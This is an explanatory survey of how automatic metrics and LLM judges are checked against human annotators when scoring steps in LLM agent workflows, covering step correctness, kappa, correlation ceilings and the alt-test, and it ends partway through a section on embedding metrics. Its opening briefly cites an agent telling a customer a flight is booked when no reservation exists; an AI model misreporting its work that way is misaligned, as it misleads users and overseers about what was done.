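# How well automatic metrics agree with human judges on the correctness of steps in LLM agent workflows

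## Workflows, steps and what it means for a step to be correct

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM, a system that produces text) running in a loop with tools. The model receives a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a company's order database, and uses the result to choose its next action. The loop usually ends when the model gives a final reply. Companies use such agents for customer service, programming, research and operating desktop software.

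A workflow is a written procedure for an agent to follow, which gives the steps, their order and the conditions under which each one applies. A run is the record of what an agent did on one occasion, including every tool call and result. Papers also call a run a trace, a trajectory or a transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the run from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. *AgentEval* (2026) draws the expected workflow and the actual run as separate graphs, then compares them to find missing steps and unexpected branches.

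The word "workflow" has a second meaning in this field. In *Building effective agents*, Willison reports that two Anthropic engineers use it for software in which developers connect several LLM calls along a fixed path, as opposed to an agent that directs itself. Research on scoring workflows mostly uses the word to mean the written procedure.

Many companies have no up-to-date written procedure. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, therefore had LLMs extract workflows from records of past customer-service conversations. An extracted workflow is a prediction, and somebody has to compare it with a reference workflow, meaning one that people take as correct. The short reference workflow below, for a customer who wants their money back, builds on a fragment that Choubey and colleagues use as an illustration:

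1. Ask for the order ID.
2. Check whether the item has shipped.
3. If it has not shipped, issue a refund.
4. If it has shipped, ask for the membership level.
5. Approve the return for gold members; ask anyone else for the receipt.

No single run should contain all five steps. A customer whose item is still in the warehouse needs steps 1, 2 and 3. A customer whose item has shipped needs steps 1, 2, 4 and one of the two halves of step 5, so there are three possible paths. Real workflows branch more. Choubey and colleagues count ten paths for a complaint about a bill for something the customer never bought, and 26 for some account changes.

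### Why score steps at all

Judging only the outcome would be simpler, and there is a decent case for it. Anthropic warns that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls is "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. One Claude model failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result.

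A correct outcome can hide an incorrect step, though. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk whose written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. An agent that skips the check but refunds the right amount sends the customer exactly the same reply as an agent that followed the procedure. The simulated payment tool also lets the refund through, as a real one would. Someone reading only the reply couldn't tell that the agent could also refund the next customer, who may not be eligible.

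Outcome scores are also coarse. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that fails at the first subgoal of a long computer task and one that fails at the ninth both score zero if neither produces the final file. Agents can also do harm before a run ends. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email in error and deleting an essential file, neither of which an agent can undo. It adds that step scores help in training, where a single score for a long run gives little information about which actions contributed to the result.

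Step scores have their own weakness, because they usually count every step equally. Choubey and colleagues illustrate this with three errors in a workflow that covers ten customer scenarios. The first blocks all ten, the second blocks the five in which the customer gives a full name instead of an account ID, and the third blocks the two that involve gold members. A plain count of wrong steps treats these errors alike. Similarly, a mistake in step 1 of the refund workflow can spoil every conversation, while a mistake about gold members in step 5 affects only gold members whose items have shipped.

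### Four meanings of "correct"

Suppose the shipping tool returns "not shipped" and the agent asks for the customer's membership level anyway. The reference includes this as step 4, but only for orders that have shipped, and the customer should already have a refund. Two annotators (people who label or rate steps) could disagree about whether the step is correct without either misreading anything, because "correct" can refer to at least four different properties.

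The weakest form of correctness is that the step appears somewhere in the reference, in whatever words. A stronger form is that the step follows from the right condition. *DRFLOW* (2026), a benchmark for predicting workflows tailored to a particular user, scores these separately and also scores whether the matched steps keep their relative order. A predicted workflow can therefore get credit for containing a step and lose credit for putting it on the wrong branch.

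Whether a step is reasonable depends on what the agent knew at the time. Fan and colleagues instruct LLM judges (language models that label another system's output) to assess each step using only the information available up to that point. If an agent tries a valid web address and the server returns an error, the attempt was still reasonable.

A step can also be judged by progress, or whether it brought the task closer to completion. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call this utility and find two definitions of it in the literature. Under the first, a step is useful if it is part of a known correct solution. Under the second, its utility depends on how likely the right answer is after that step. They stress that utility and logical validity do not always coincide. On a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, they report, cases of a correct answer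 with an invalid solution reached 51.8 per cent.

Four possible steps in the refund workflow show how the properties can separate:

| What the agent does | In the reference? | Condition met? | Reasonable at the time? | Advances the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the membership level after the tool returned "not shipped" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Asks for the membership level after an out-of-date record wrongly showed "shipped" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
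| Finds the order by email address because the customer has lost the ID | No | None applies | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds without checking, and the item happens not to have shipped | Yes | Yes, by luck | No | Yes |

The two middle rows probably cause the most trouble in practice. An annotator who requires the agent to match the reference will mark the email search as wrong, even though it may be the best action available. The agent with the out-of-date record follows the workflow but still takes the customer down the wrong branch.

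Reasonableness in this sense applies to runs and not to written workflows, because it depends on what the agent knew when it took a step. Someone comparing two written workflows mostly looks at which steps are present, their conditions and their order.

Annotation schemes also differ in whether they combine the properties into one label. In Fan and colleagues' scheme, a step must be both factually correct and clearly helpful to get the top label, and sensible steps that achieve little get a neutral label. Wang and colleagues instead ask annotators separately which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress on it and whether it completes it. Even the narrow question about progress can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues accept that a judge could defend either answer when an agent's edit adds both a feature and a bug to a program.

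### A valid alternative order

Some steps in a workflow must follow a particular order, while others are in order only because somebody wrote them down that way. In the refund workflow, the shipping check has to come before the refund, but the membership question may not need to come after the shipping check. An agent that asks for the membership level straight after the order ID, and only then checks shipping, still brings every customer to the right result, though it asks customers whose items have not shipped one needless question. A strict annotator will object that step 4 has lost its condition, while a lenient one will consider the new order harmless.

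*DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing evaluators for relying mostly on a single reference path, which penalises legitimate alternatives. One remedy is to store the reference as a graph of dependencies and accept any order in which each step comes after the steps it depends on. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) describes an ideal score of this kind, which takes the best match over all permitted orders, but the version it runs compares the prediction with only one, the order in which the reference lists its steps.

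Developers can also choose how strict to be. *Evaluation Criteria*, a page in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes three ways to match a run's tool calls against an expected list. Suppose the list is "check shipping, issue refund". An agent that looks up the membership level between the two calls fails the exact match but passes the in-order match, which allows extra calls. An agent that issues the refund before checking shipping fails both and passes only the match that ignores order. This loosest setting suits a batch of interchangeable searches, but here it would approve a refund issued before the agent had checked whether it was due.

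### Two steps merged into one

A predicted workflow might combine steps 2 and 3, without losing any content, into the single line "Check whether the item has shipped and, if it has not, issue a refund." If a scoring method matches each predicted step to at most one reference step, as WorkflowPerturb does, the prediction covers at most four of the five reference steps. If one predicted step may match several reference steps, it covers all five. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares the reasoning of multilingual models, allows such many-to-one matches so that two traces can express the same content in steps of different sizes.

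Choubey and colleagues found that models often merged steps, particularly near the start of a workflow, and classed this as an efficiency issue that did not hurt performance. In the example they print, however, the merged step omits an option. The reference workflow has the agent ask first for a full name or an account ID, and then for an email address, an order ID and a username. The predicted workflow combines these into one request but leaves out the account ID, so a customer who can give only an account ID cannot proceed. An annotator who accepts merged steps has to notice such omissions.

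This depends on what counts as one step. Lee and Hockenmaier note that software often splits reasoning into steps at sentence ends or blank lines, so the size of a step varies with how a model formats its output. Fan and colleagues count each message from the agent as one step, so an agent that asks for the order ID and the membership level in the same message gets one label for both requests, even if only one was appropriate.

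### A sound step built on an earlier mistake

A customer might give the right order ID, but the agent mistypes it when checking the shipping status. The tool returns "shipped", which is the status of someone else's order. The agent then asks for the membership level, learns that the customer is a gold member, and approves the return. Given what the tool returned, the last two actions follow the workflow, but they don't help the customer, whose item has not shipped. Researchers call this error propagation, and they disagree about how to label it.

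*ProcessBench* (2024), a dataset of errors in mathematical solutions, avoids the problem by requiring only the earliest error to be identified, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps becomes debatable. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, distinguish a "native error", which is wrong in itself, from an "accumulation error", a step that is valid in isolation but rests on at least one faulty earlier step. Fan and colleagues mark every dependent step as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) is somewhat less strict, in that a later step can still be correct if it only restates the situation, but not if it uses the error to advance the argument.

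The choice greatly changes the share of steps judged correct. In the run with the mistyped ID, an annotator who judges each of the four actions on its own terms finds three correct, or 75 per cent. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, only the opening question is correct, which gives 25 per cent. Their rule is also slightly at odds with their warning against hindsight, since an agent that acts sensibly on a bad result can still be marked wrong.

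Fan and colleagues had LLM judges choose the best of eight runs on each of a set of research tasks, with and without the propagation rule. Removing the rule lowered the accuracy of the chosen runs from 64.2 to 50.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, and from 58.5 to 52.8 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. With the non-thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy rose from 49.1 to 52.8 per cent. The rule seems to help when the judge is good enough to trace a chain of errors, though three judges are limited evidence.

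Finding the step that caused a failure is another separate problem. *DeFA* (2026) looks for the step where a correct alternative was feasible and would have turned failure into success. In one of its examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings at step 16 and outputs a wrong count at step 19. DeFA selects step 16 as the cause, which matches the human annotation.

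### What annotators have to settle first

The word "correct" alone doesn't settle any of these cases, so annotators have to agree on rules for order, merged steps and inherited mistakes before anyone can compare a metric with their labels. If annotators accept merged steps but the metric allows only one-to-one matches, the two will disagree on every merged step, and that disagreement won't show how well the metric recognises incorrect steps.

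Leaving the rules open appears to lower agreement between annotators. In an initial study, Choubey and colleagues asked annotators whether ten extracted workflows accurately represented each step of the reference. The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues, who asked separate questions about each step, report values between 0.847 and 0.987. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues' annotators labelled runs rather than written workflows, and had passed tests and practised on sample tasks beforehand. Still, the narrower questions probably helped.

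## How agreement is calculated and how disagreement between people limits it

The simplest way to compare two sets of labels is to count how often they match. If two annotators label the same 100 steps as correct or incorrect and agree on 88, their percent agreement is 88%. Agreement between an annotator and an LLM judge is calculated the same way, and some papers call that result StepAcc.

Percent agreement is hard to interpret because labellers sometimes match by chance, and how often they do varies between datasets. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people who label at random will match half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three. Chance agreement also rises when one category is much more common than the others. If 95 per cent of items belong to one category, two people who guess in those proportions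 will match 90.5 per cent of the time, so 90 per cent agreement would be slightly worse than guessing.

### Kappa and rare errors

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, proposed a statistic that removes this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would give the same label if each kept their own rate of using each label but applied the labels independently of the other. The table shows it for two sets of 100 steps, the first mostly correct and the second evenly split between correct and incorrect.

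| | Mostly correct | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators label the step correct | 84 | 44 |
| Only the first labels it correct | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second labels it correct | 6 | 6 |
| Both label it incorrect | 4 | 44 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the first set, each annotator labels 90 steps correct. By chance, they would both choose "correct" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and "incorrect" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. In the second set, chance agreement is 0.50, and the same 88 matches give a kappa of 0.76.

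Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, and it also occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, answering "yes" for 52 of them and "no" for one. Their kappa was 0.18. When the 53 agreements were instead split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

Some statisticians consider it a defect that kappa falls when one label dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60 per cent of items, and compares kappa with AC1, which corrects for chance differently and stays close to the observed agreement. But the low kappa is informative when the goal is to find faulty steps. In the mostly correct set, the annotators agree on only four of the 16 steps that at least one of them marks as incorrect.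 In the evenly split set, they agree on 44 out of 56.

An LLM judge that labels every step in the mostly correct set as correct agrees with either annotator 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than the annotators agree with each other. Yet its kappa is zero, and it has found no errors. Since most steps from a good agent are correct, a high StepAcc means little unless the reader knows how many steps were incorrect. The four counts themselves are probably the most useful thing a paper can report.

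The prevalence effect also makes it risky to compare kappas from different datasets, because equally careful annotators can get different kappas if one dataset has fewer errors. This is another reason to be cautious about the gap between Choubey and colleagues' kappa and those of Wang and colleagues.

### When some disagreements are worse than others

Kappa counts every disagreement equally, so it is a poor fit for schemes like the one Fan and colleagues use, where a neutral label sits between the good and bad ones. If one annotator calls a step wrong, another who calls it neutral disagrees less than one who gives it the top label.

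Weighted kappa (Cohen, 1968) assigns a penalty to each pair of labels and equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio work through an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, with checks falling between the other two. They agree on 88 utterances, disagree on six between a statement and a request, with a penalty of 1, and disagree on six between a request and a check, with a penalty of 0.5. The average observed penalty is 0.09 and the expected penalty is 0.49, so weighted kappa is 0.816, compared with 0.801 for ordinary kappa. Weighting raises the score only slightly because half the disagreements carry the full penalty.

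Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It also works with any measure of distance between two labels, such as 0 or 1 for categories or the squared difference for ratings. Alpha estimates expected disagreement from the pooled labels of all the annotators, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance measures give different alphas for the same annotations. An alpha reported without its distance measure is hard to interpret.

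### Ratings and rankings

Many metrics give a workflow a numerical score, such as 0.83 or 4 out of 5, and researchers usually use correlation to compare these scores with human scores. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when one set is a straight-line function of the other with a positive slope, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between workflows' scores. This makes it less sensitive to outliers (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*).

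Two scorers can correlate highly without agreeing. If an annotator rates three workflows 3, 4 and 5, and an LLM judge rates them 1, 2 and 3, both correlations are a perfect 1, even though the two never give the same workflow the same rating. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is exactly 0. This lack of agreement matters a great deal to a company that deploys any workflow rated 4 or above, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to pick the best workflow.

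| What the annotators produce | Suitable statistic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without an order, from two annotators | Cohen's kappa | Falls when one label is rare |
| Ordered labels, from two annotators | Weighted kappa | Depends on the chosen penalties |
| Labels or ratings from several annotators, perhaps with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on the distance measure |
| Ratings, where relative differences matter | Pearson | Misses a scorer who is consistently harsh |
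| Rankings, or ratings where only order matters | Spearman | Ignores how large the differences are |

Correlation also depends on how much the workflows differ in quality. Almost any sensible metric can separate excellent workflows from very poor ones, so a test set containing both produces a high correlation. The same metric may correlate poorly on ten workflows that are all fairly good. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range, and Spearman discussed it as early as 1904.

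### Agreement on steps, workflows and systems

Suppose an annotator finds one, two, three, four and five wrong steps in five workflows of ten steps each. A metric flags as many steps as the annotator did in each workflow, but always different ones. The correlation between their five totals is 1, but they agree on only 20 of the 50 steps, and kappa is −0.43, well below chance.

Real failures are seldom this clear-cut, but a metric can get totals roughly right for reasons unrelated to the errors. For instance, if longer workflows contain more mistakes, a metric that mostly responds to length will correlate with the annotators' totals but won't help anyone repair a workflow.

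Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge marking each item as right or wrong can get the overall score exactly right while its verdicts have zero correlation with the true ones. This can happen at any agreement rate from 50 per cent to just under 100. For example, an agent might get 90 per cent of its steps right while a judge labels 90 per cent of steps correct at random. The judge's overall score would be right on average and its labels would match the true ones 82 per cent of the time, but they would contain no information about which steps are wrong.

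High agreement on single items doesn't guarantee accurate total scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. At 90 per cent agreement, a judge could in the worst case misorder two agents whose true scores differ by up to 20 percentage points. Errors need not be that one-sided in practice, but when Llama-3-70B judged the ten top models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which it is 79 per cent accurate, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

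Collecting more verdicts does not remove this kind of bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examines 23 pairs of AI systems for which human votes clearly favour one side. Three of the five judges, Sonnet, Opus and Luna, failed to reach the human preference on six, eight and 16 pairs respectively, at any sample size tested. The other two, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were less noisy than individual people. They reproduced the human preference with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, whereas human votes needed at least 50 on eight pairs.

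Biases can also cancel when a judge compares two models. In one case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the judge, Gemma 4 31B, underestimated two models by about the same amount on engineering questions, so its estimate of the difference between them was accurate "only by luck". A judge that ranks one pair of agents correctly may therefore rank another pair incorrectly.

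A developer choosing between two agents can rely on a metric if its totals are right for both agents, but someone who wants to know which step to fix needs evidence that the metric agrees with human judges on individual steps.

### The human ceiling

Annotators make mistakes, so even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with their scores. Classical test theory, which grew out of Spearman's 1904 work, gives a way to calculate the highest possible correlation. It treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and an error.

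Let T be the variance of the workflows' true scores and E the variance of an annotator's errors. Assume that two annotators have the same error variance and that their errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The two annotators' scores then have only the true score in common, so their covariance is T, and each annotator's scores have a variance of T + E. The correlation between them is:

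r = T ÷ (T + E)

If r is 0.80, about 80 per cent of the variance in one annotator's scores comes from real differences between workflows and the rest is noise. A perfect metric outputs the true score. Its covariance with an annotator is also T, but its own variance is only T, because it makes no errors. Its correlation with that annotator is therefore:

T ÷ √(T × (T + E)) = √r

The square root of 0.80 is 0.89, and this is the human ceiling for a metric that researchers compare with one of these annotators.

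Averaging the annotators' scores raises the ceiling on a metric's correlation with them, because independent errors partly cancel. If r is the correlation between two annotators, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k annotators as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). For two annotators whose scores correlate at 0.80, the reliability is 1.6 ÷ 1.8, or 0.889. A perfect metric would correlate with their mean at the square root of this, 0.94. The table gives the ceiling for other cases.

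| Correlation between annotators | Ceiling against one annotator | Against the mean of two | Against the mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Noise in the annotators' scores also shrinks every correlation between those scores and an imperfect metric, an effect called attenuation. Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would have been without the noise. For example, if two annotators correlate at 0.80 and a metric correlates with one of them at 0.70, the metric would correlate with the true scores at about 0.78. Adding workflows would make the estimate of 0.70 more precise but would not move it towards 0.78, a point that the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes about errors of observation in general. Improving the labels or averaging more of them would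 move it closer.

### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Many papers skip this calculation and treat the agreement between annotators as the ceiling. *Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers* (2023) lists this as one of two common shortcuts, the other being to treat combined human labels as the truth. In the example above, the first shortcut would put the ceiling at 0.80, but the actual ceiling is 0.89 against one annotator and 0.94 against the mean. A metric scoring 0.82 would therefore look superhuman even though it could still improve considerably.

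A metric can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, because a comparison between two annotators includes both people's mistakes, while a comparison between an annotator and a perfect metric includes only one person's. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran simulations in which a model exceeded the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy. They add that earlier work had found many real systems that did so.

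Comparing an LLM judge with a majority vote can make the judge look better than individual annotators when it is only as accurate as they are. Suppose three annotators mark steps as correct or incorrect, each is right on 90 per cent of them, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 82 per cent of the steps, since both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent. Their majority vote is right on 97 per cent. A fourth, equally accurate annotator would agree with that vote on 88 per cent, and so would an equally accurate LLM judge. A paper could then truthfully report that the judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. A judge that was right on 95 per cent of the steps would match the vote on about 92 per cent.

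If researchers score each annotator against a majority that includes the annotator's own vote, agreement in this example rises from 88 to 91 per cent, and a judge of equal skill looks worse than a person. Leaving out the annotator's own vote fixes the problem for that annotator, but the remaining two votes can tie.

### Mistakes that annotators share

The square-root formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent, but annotators who follow the same guidelines may well misread a workflow in the same way. For example, both might approve a merged step because neither notices that it omits the account ID. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

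Mistakes that annotators share can have a large effect on the ceiling. Suppose real differences in quality account for 60 per cent of the variance in each annotator's scores, a mistake both annotators make accounts for 20 per cent, and each annotator's own errors account for the remaining 20 per cent. The annotators' scores still correlate at 0.80, because the shared mistake counts as agreement. A perfect metric correlates with either annotator at the square root of 0.60, or 0.77. An otherwise perfect metric that reproduces the shared mistake correlates at 0.89, so anyone choosing between the two by these figures would pick the worse metric.

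The correlation between annotators is 0.80 with or without the shared mistake, so it cannot show whether the mistake exists. Training annotators together may make the mistake harder to spot. Practice and discussion remove careless errors, but they can also spread one person's misreading to the whole group. Detecting a shared mistake requires evidence from outside the group, such as a specialist's review or an error that researchers inserted.

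LLM judges also share mistakes with one another, so a panel of them adds less information than its size suggests. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes instead of one from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, raised accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates that, on three sets of language-inference questions, a 32-judge panel is equivalent to between about two and six and a half people, depending on the set and the estimation method. It also found that the choice of judges mattered more than their number.

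*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that people often disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and that treating all such variation as noise is a mistake. For example, annotators may disagree about an agent that asks for the membership level slightly early. This is an objection to the whole calculation, because the average of many annotators then measures how popular each reading is, and there may be no true score for a metric to recover. The ceiling makes most sense after the annotators have agreed on rules for such cases.

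### Uncertainty in a correlation

Studies often include few workflows, so their correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval relies on Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which turns a correlation r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution and a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of items. The ends of the interval are z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back into correlations.

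For a correlation of 0.80 across 50 workflows, Fisher's z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.146, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.88. With 200 workflows, it runs from 0.74 to 0.84. If the 0.80 is the correlation between two annotators, the ceiling on a metric's correlation with one annotator could plausibly be from 0.82 to 0.94 with 50 workflows.

The formula requires independent items, and steps in the same workflow are not independent. Fifty workflows of ten steps each therefore provide less evidence than 500 independent steps would, particularly if one early mistake makes the later steps wrong. One solution is a bootstrap that randomly resamples whole workflows many times and recalculates the statistic on each resample.

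Comparing two metrics needs a different test. Both metrics' correlations with the annotators are calculated from the same workflows and human scores, so they tend to rise and fall together. Checking whether their confidence intervals overlap doesn't account for this. *Tests for comparing elements of a correlation matrix* (1980), by James Steiger, reviews suitable methods. *Calculation for the Test of the Difference* (2013) implements a version in which the user enters both correlations, the correlation between the two metrics and the sample size. The program then applies Fisher's transformation, calculates the covariance of the two estimates and performs a z-test.

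Williams's test serves the same purpose, using a t statistic. The documentation for *r.test function*, part of a statistics package, gives an example with 103 cases in which the two correlations are 0.4 and 0.5, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.1. The resulting t of −0.89 is far from significant. If the predictors correlated at 0.9, t would be −2.60, significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two metrics that score workflows in similar ways will often correlate that strongly. Readers can't run the test if a paper reports each metric's correlation with people but omits the correlation between the metrics.

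### When a judge may replace an annotator

None of these statistics shows whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, say there is no agreed answer to questions such as whether an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.6 is sufficient. They suggest testing whether the judge agrees with a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does.

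The alt-test needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. It sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both. Each one's advantage probability is the share of items on which they do at least as well as the other. The judge beats the annotator if its probability is significantly higher than the annotator's probability minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a machine. The alt-test repeats this for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

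Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets, none of which concerned agent workflows. On nine datasets, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompting. Raw accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model passed. GPT-4o passed on a task about relationships between words, although it matched the majority label on only 38 per cent of items. People found that task hard too, and any two of them agreed only a third of the time. On a task comparing chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68 per cent of items but failed against every annotator.

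A judge can pass with a somewhat lower advantage probability than the people it replaces, because the test allows a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of ε affects whether a judge passes, and at 0.1 the best LLM failed on three of the datasets however many items the test included.

The test also defines success as matching the group of annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their rules predicts the majority label, or the mean when the annotators give ratings. That judge would therefore repeat the annotators' mistake if most of them overlooked the missing account ID.

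Others have started to use the alt-test. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, ran it on solutions written by people. Only two judges passed, GPT-5.4-mini with a winning rate of 0.80 and Opus 4.7 with 0.60. Because the test used only about 30 solutions, *BenGER* treats the result as promising but not established.

The alt-test requires the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange when each item is a long run. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of those labels with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel with alpha for the mixed panel. By default, the mixed panel may have up to 10 per cent more disagreement than the all-human panel. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60,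 disagreement is 0.40, and the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if the fall is smaller than the allowed amount in at least about 95 per cent of the resamples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35 per cent. Using each judge's best prompting method raised this to 47 per cent, but this count is generous because a user would have to know the best prompt in advance. Success depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then hardly any shared judgement for a machine to preserve.

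Researchers can also use the judge to get more information from a small number of human labels. The judge scores many items, and people label a small random sample of them. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human labels on that sample estimates the judge's bias, which researchers then subtract. Dorner and colleagues show that the benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. At best, each human label is as informative as 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels would be without the judge, or about 1.6 labels when ρ is 0.6.

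They also prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the score of the model it is judging, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. For example, if an agent gets 90 per cent of its steps right and a judge agrees with the true labels 88 per cent of the time, 200 human labels plus any number of machine labels would give no more precision than 400 human labels alone. In their experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

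The limit does not hold where judging is much easier than doing the task. This may be true when a judge compares a step with a reference workflow, because the judge has access to the answer and the agent did not.

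## How the five kinds of metric score a workflow

All five kinds of metric compare a predicted workflow with a reference workflow and give a single number. Choubey and colleagues defined a version of each for their customer-service workflows. The arithmetic is simple, but every metric needs a model for part of the scoring.

The table shows the five-step refund workflow beside two predictions. Candidate A swaps the conditions in steps 3 and 4. Candidate B merges steps 1 and 2 and rewords the others without changing their meaning.

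| Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for the order ID. | 1. Get the order ID and look up whether the item has shipped. |
| 2. Check whether the item has shipped. | 2. Check whether the item has shipped. | (part of step 1) |
| 3. If it has not shipped, issue a refund. | 3. If it has shipped, issue a refund. | 2. Give customers their money back if the item is still in the warehouse. |
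| 4. If it has shipped, ask for the membership level. | 4. If it has not shipped, ask for the membership level. | 3. If the item has left the warehouse, find out which membership tier the customer has. |
| 5. Approve the return for gold members; ask anyone else for the receipt. | 5. Approve the return for gold members; ask anyone else for the receipt. | 4. Accept the return if the customer has gold status; otherwise, request the receipt. |

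Candidate A treats every customer incorrectly. Customers whose items have shipped get a refund and keep the item, while those whose items are still in the warehouse have to arrange a return for something they never received. Candidate B treats everyone correctly, so a good metric should score it much higher.

| Metric | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (invented values) | 50 | 10 |
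| Edit distance | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Step accuracy | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Likert-scale grading | Up to the model | Up to the model |
| Question-answer check | 0.67 | 1.00 |

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Choubey and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers by default, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*. The whole workflow gets one vector, whether it has five steps or forty.

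Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. OpenAI's vectors all have length 1, as OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* explains, so the division is unnecessary. For example, the two-entry vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 here, and the score is one over the distance:

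embedding score = 1 ÷ cosine distance

These two vectors would score 25. Nobody can work out the real vectors for A and B by hand, so the scores in the table are based on illustrative similarities of 0.98 and 0.90.

With the invented values, the wrong candidate scores higher, and the same might well happen with a real embedding model. Candidate A differs from the reference only in that "not" has moved from step 3 to step 4, so a program that merely counted words couldn't tell the two apart. Candidate B keeps the meaning but changes most of the words.

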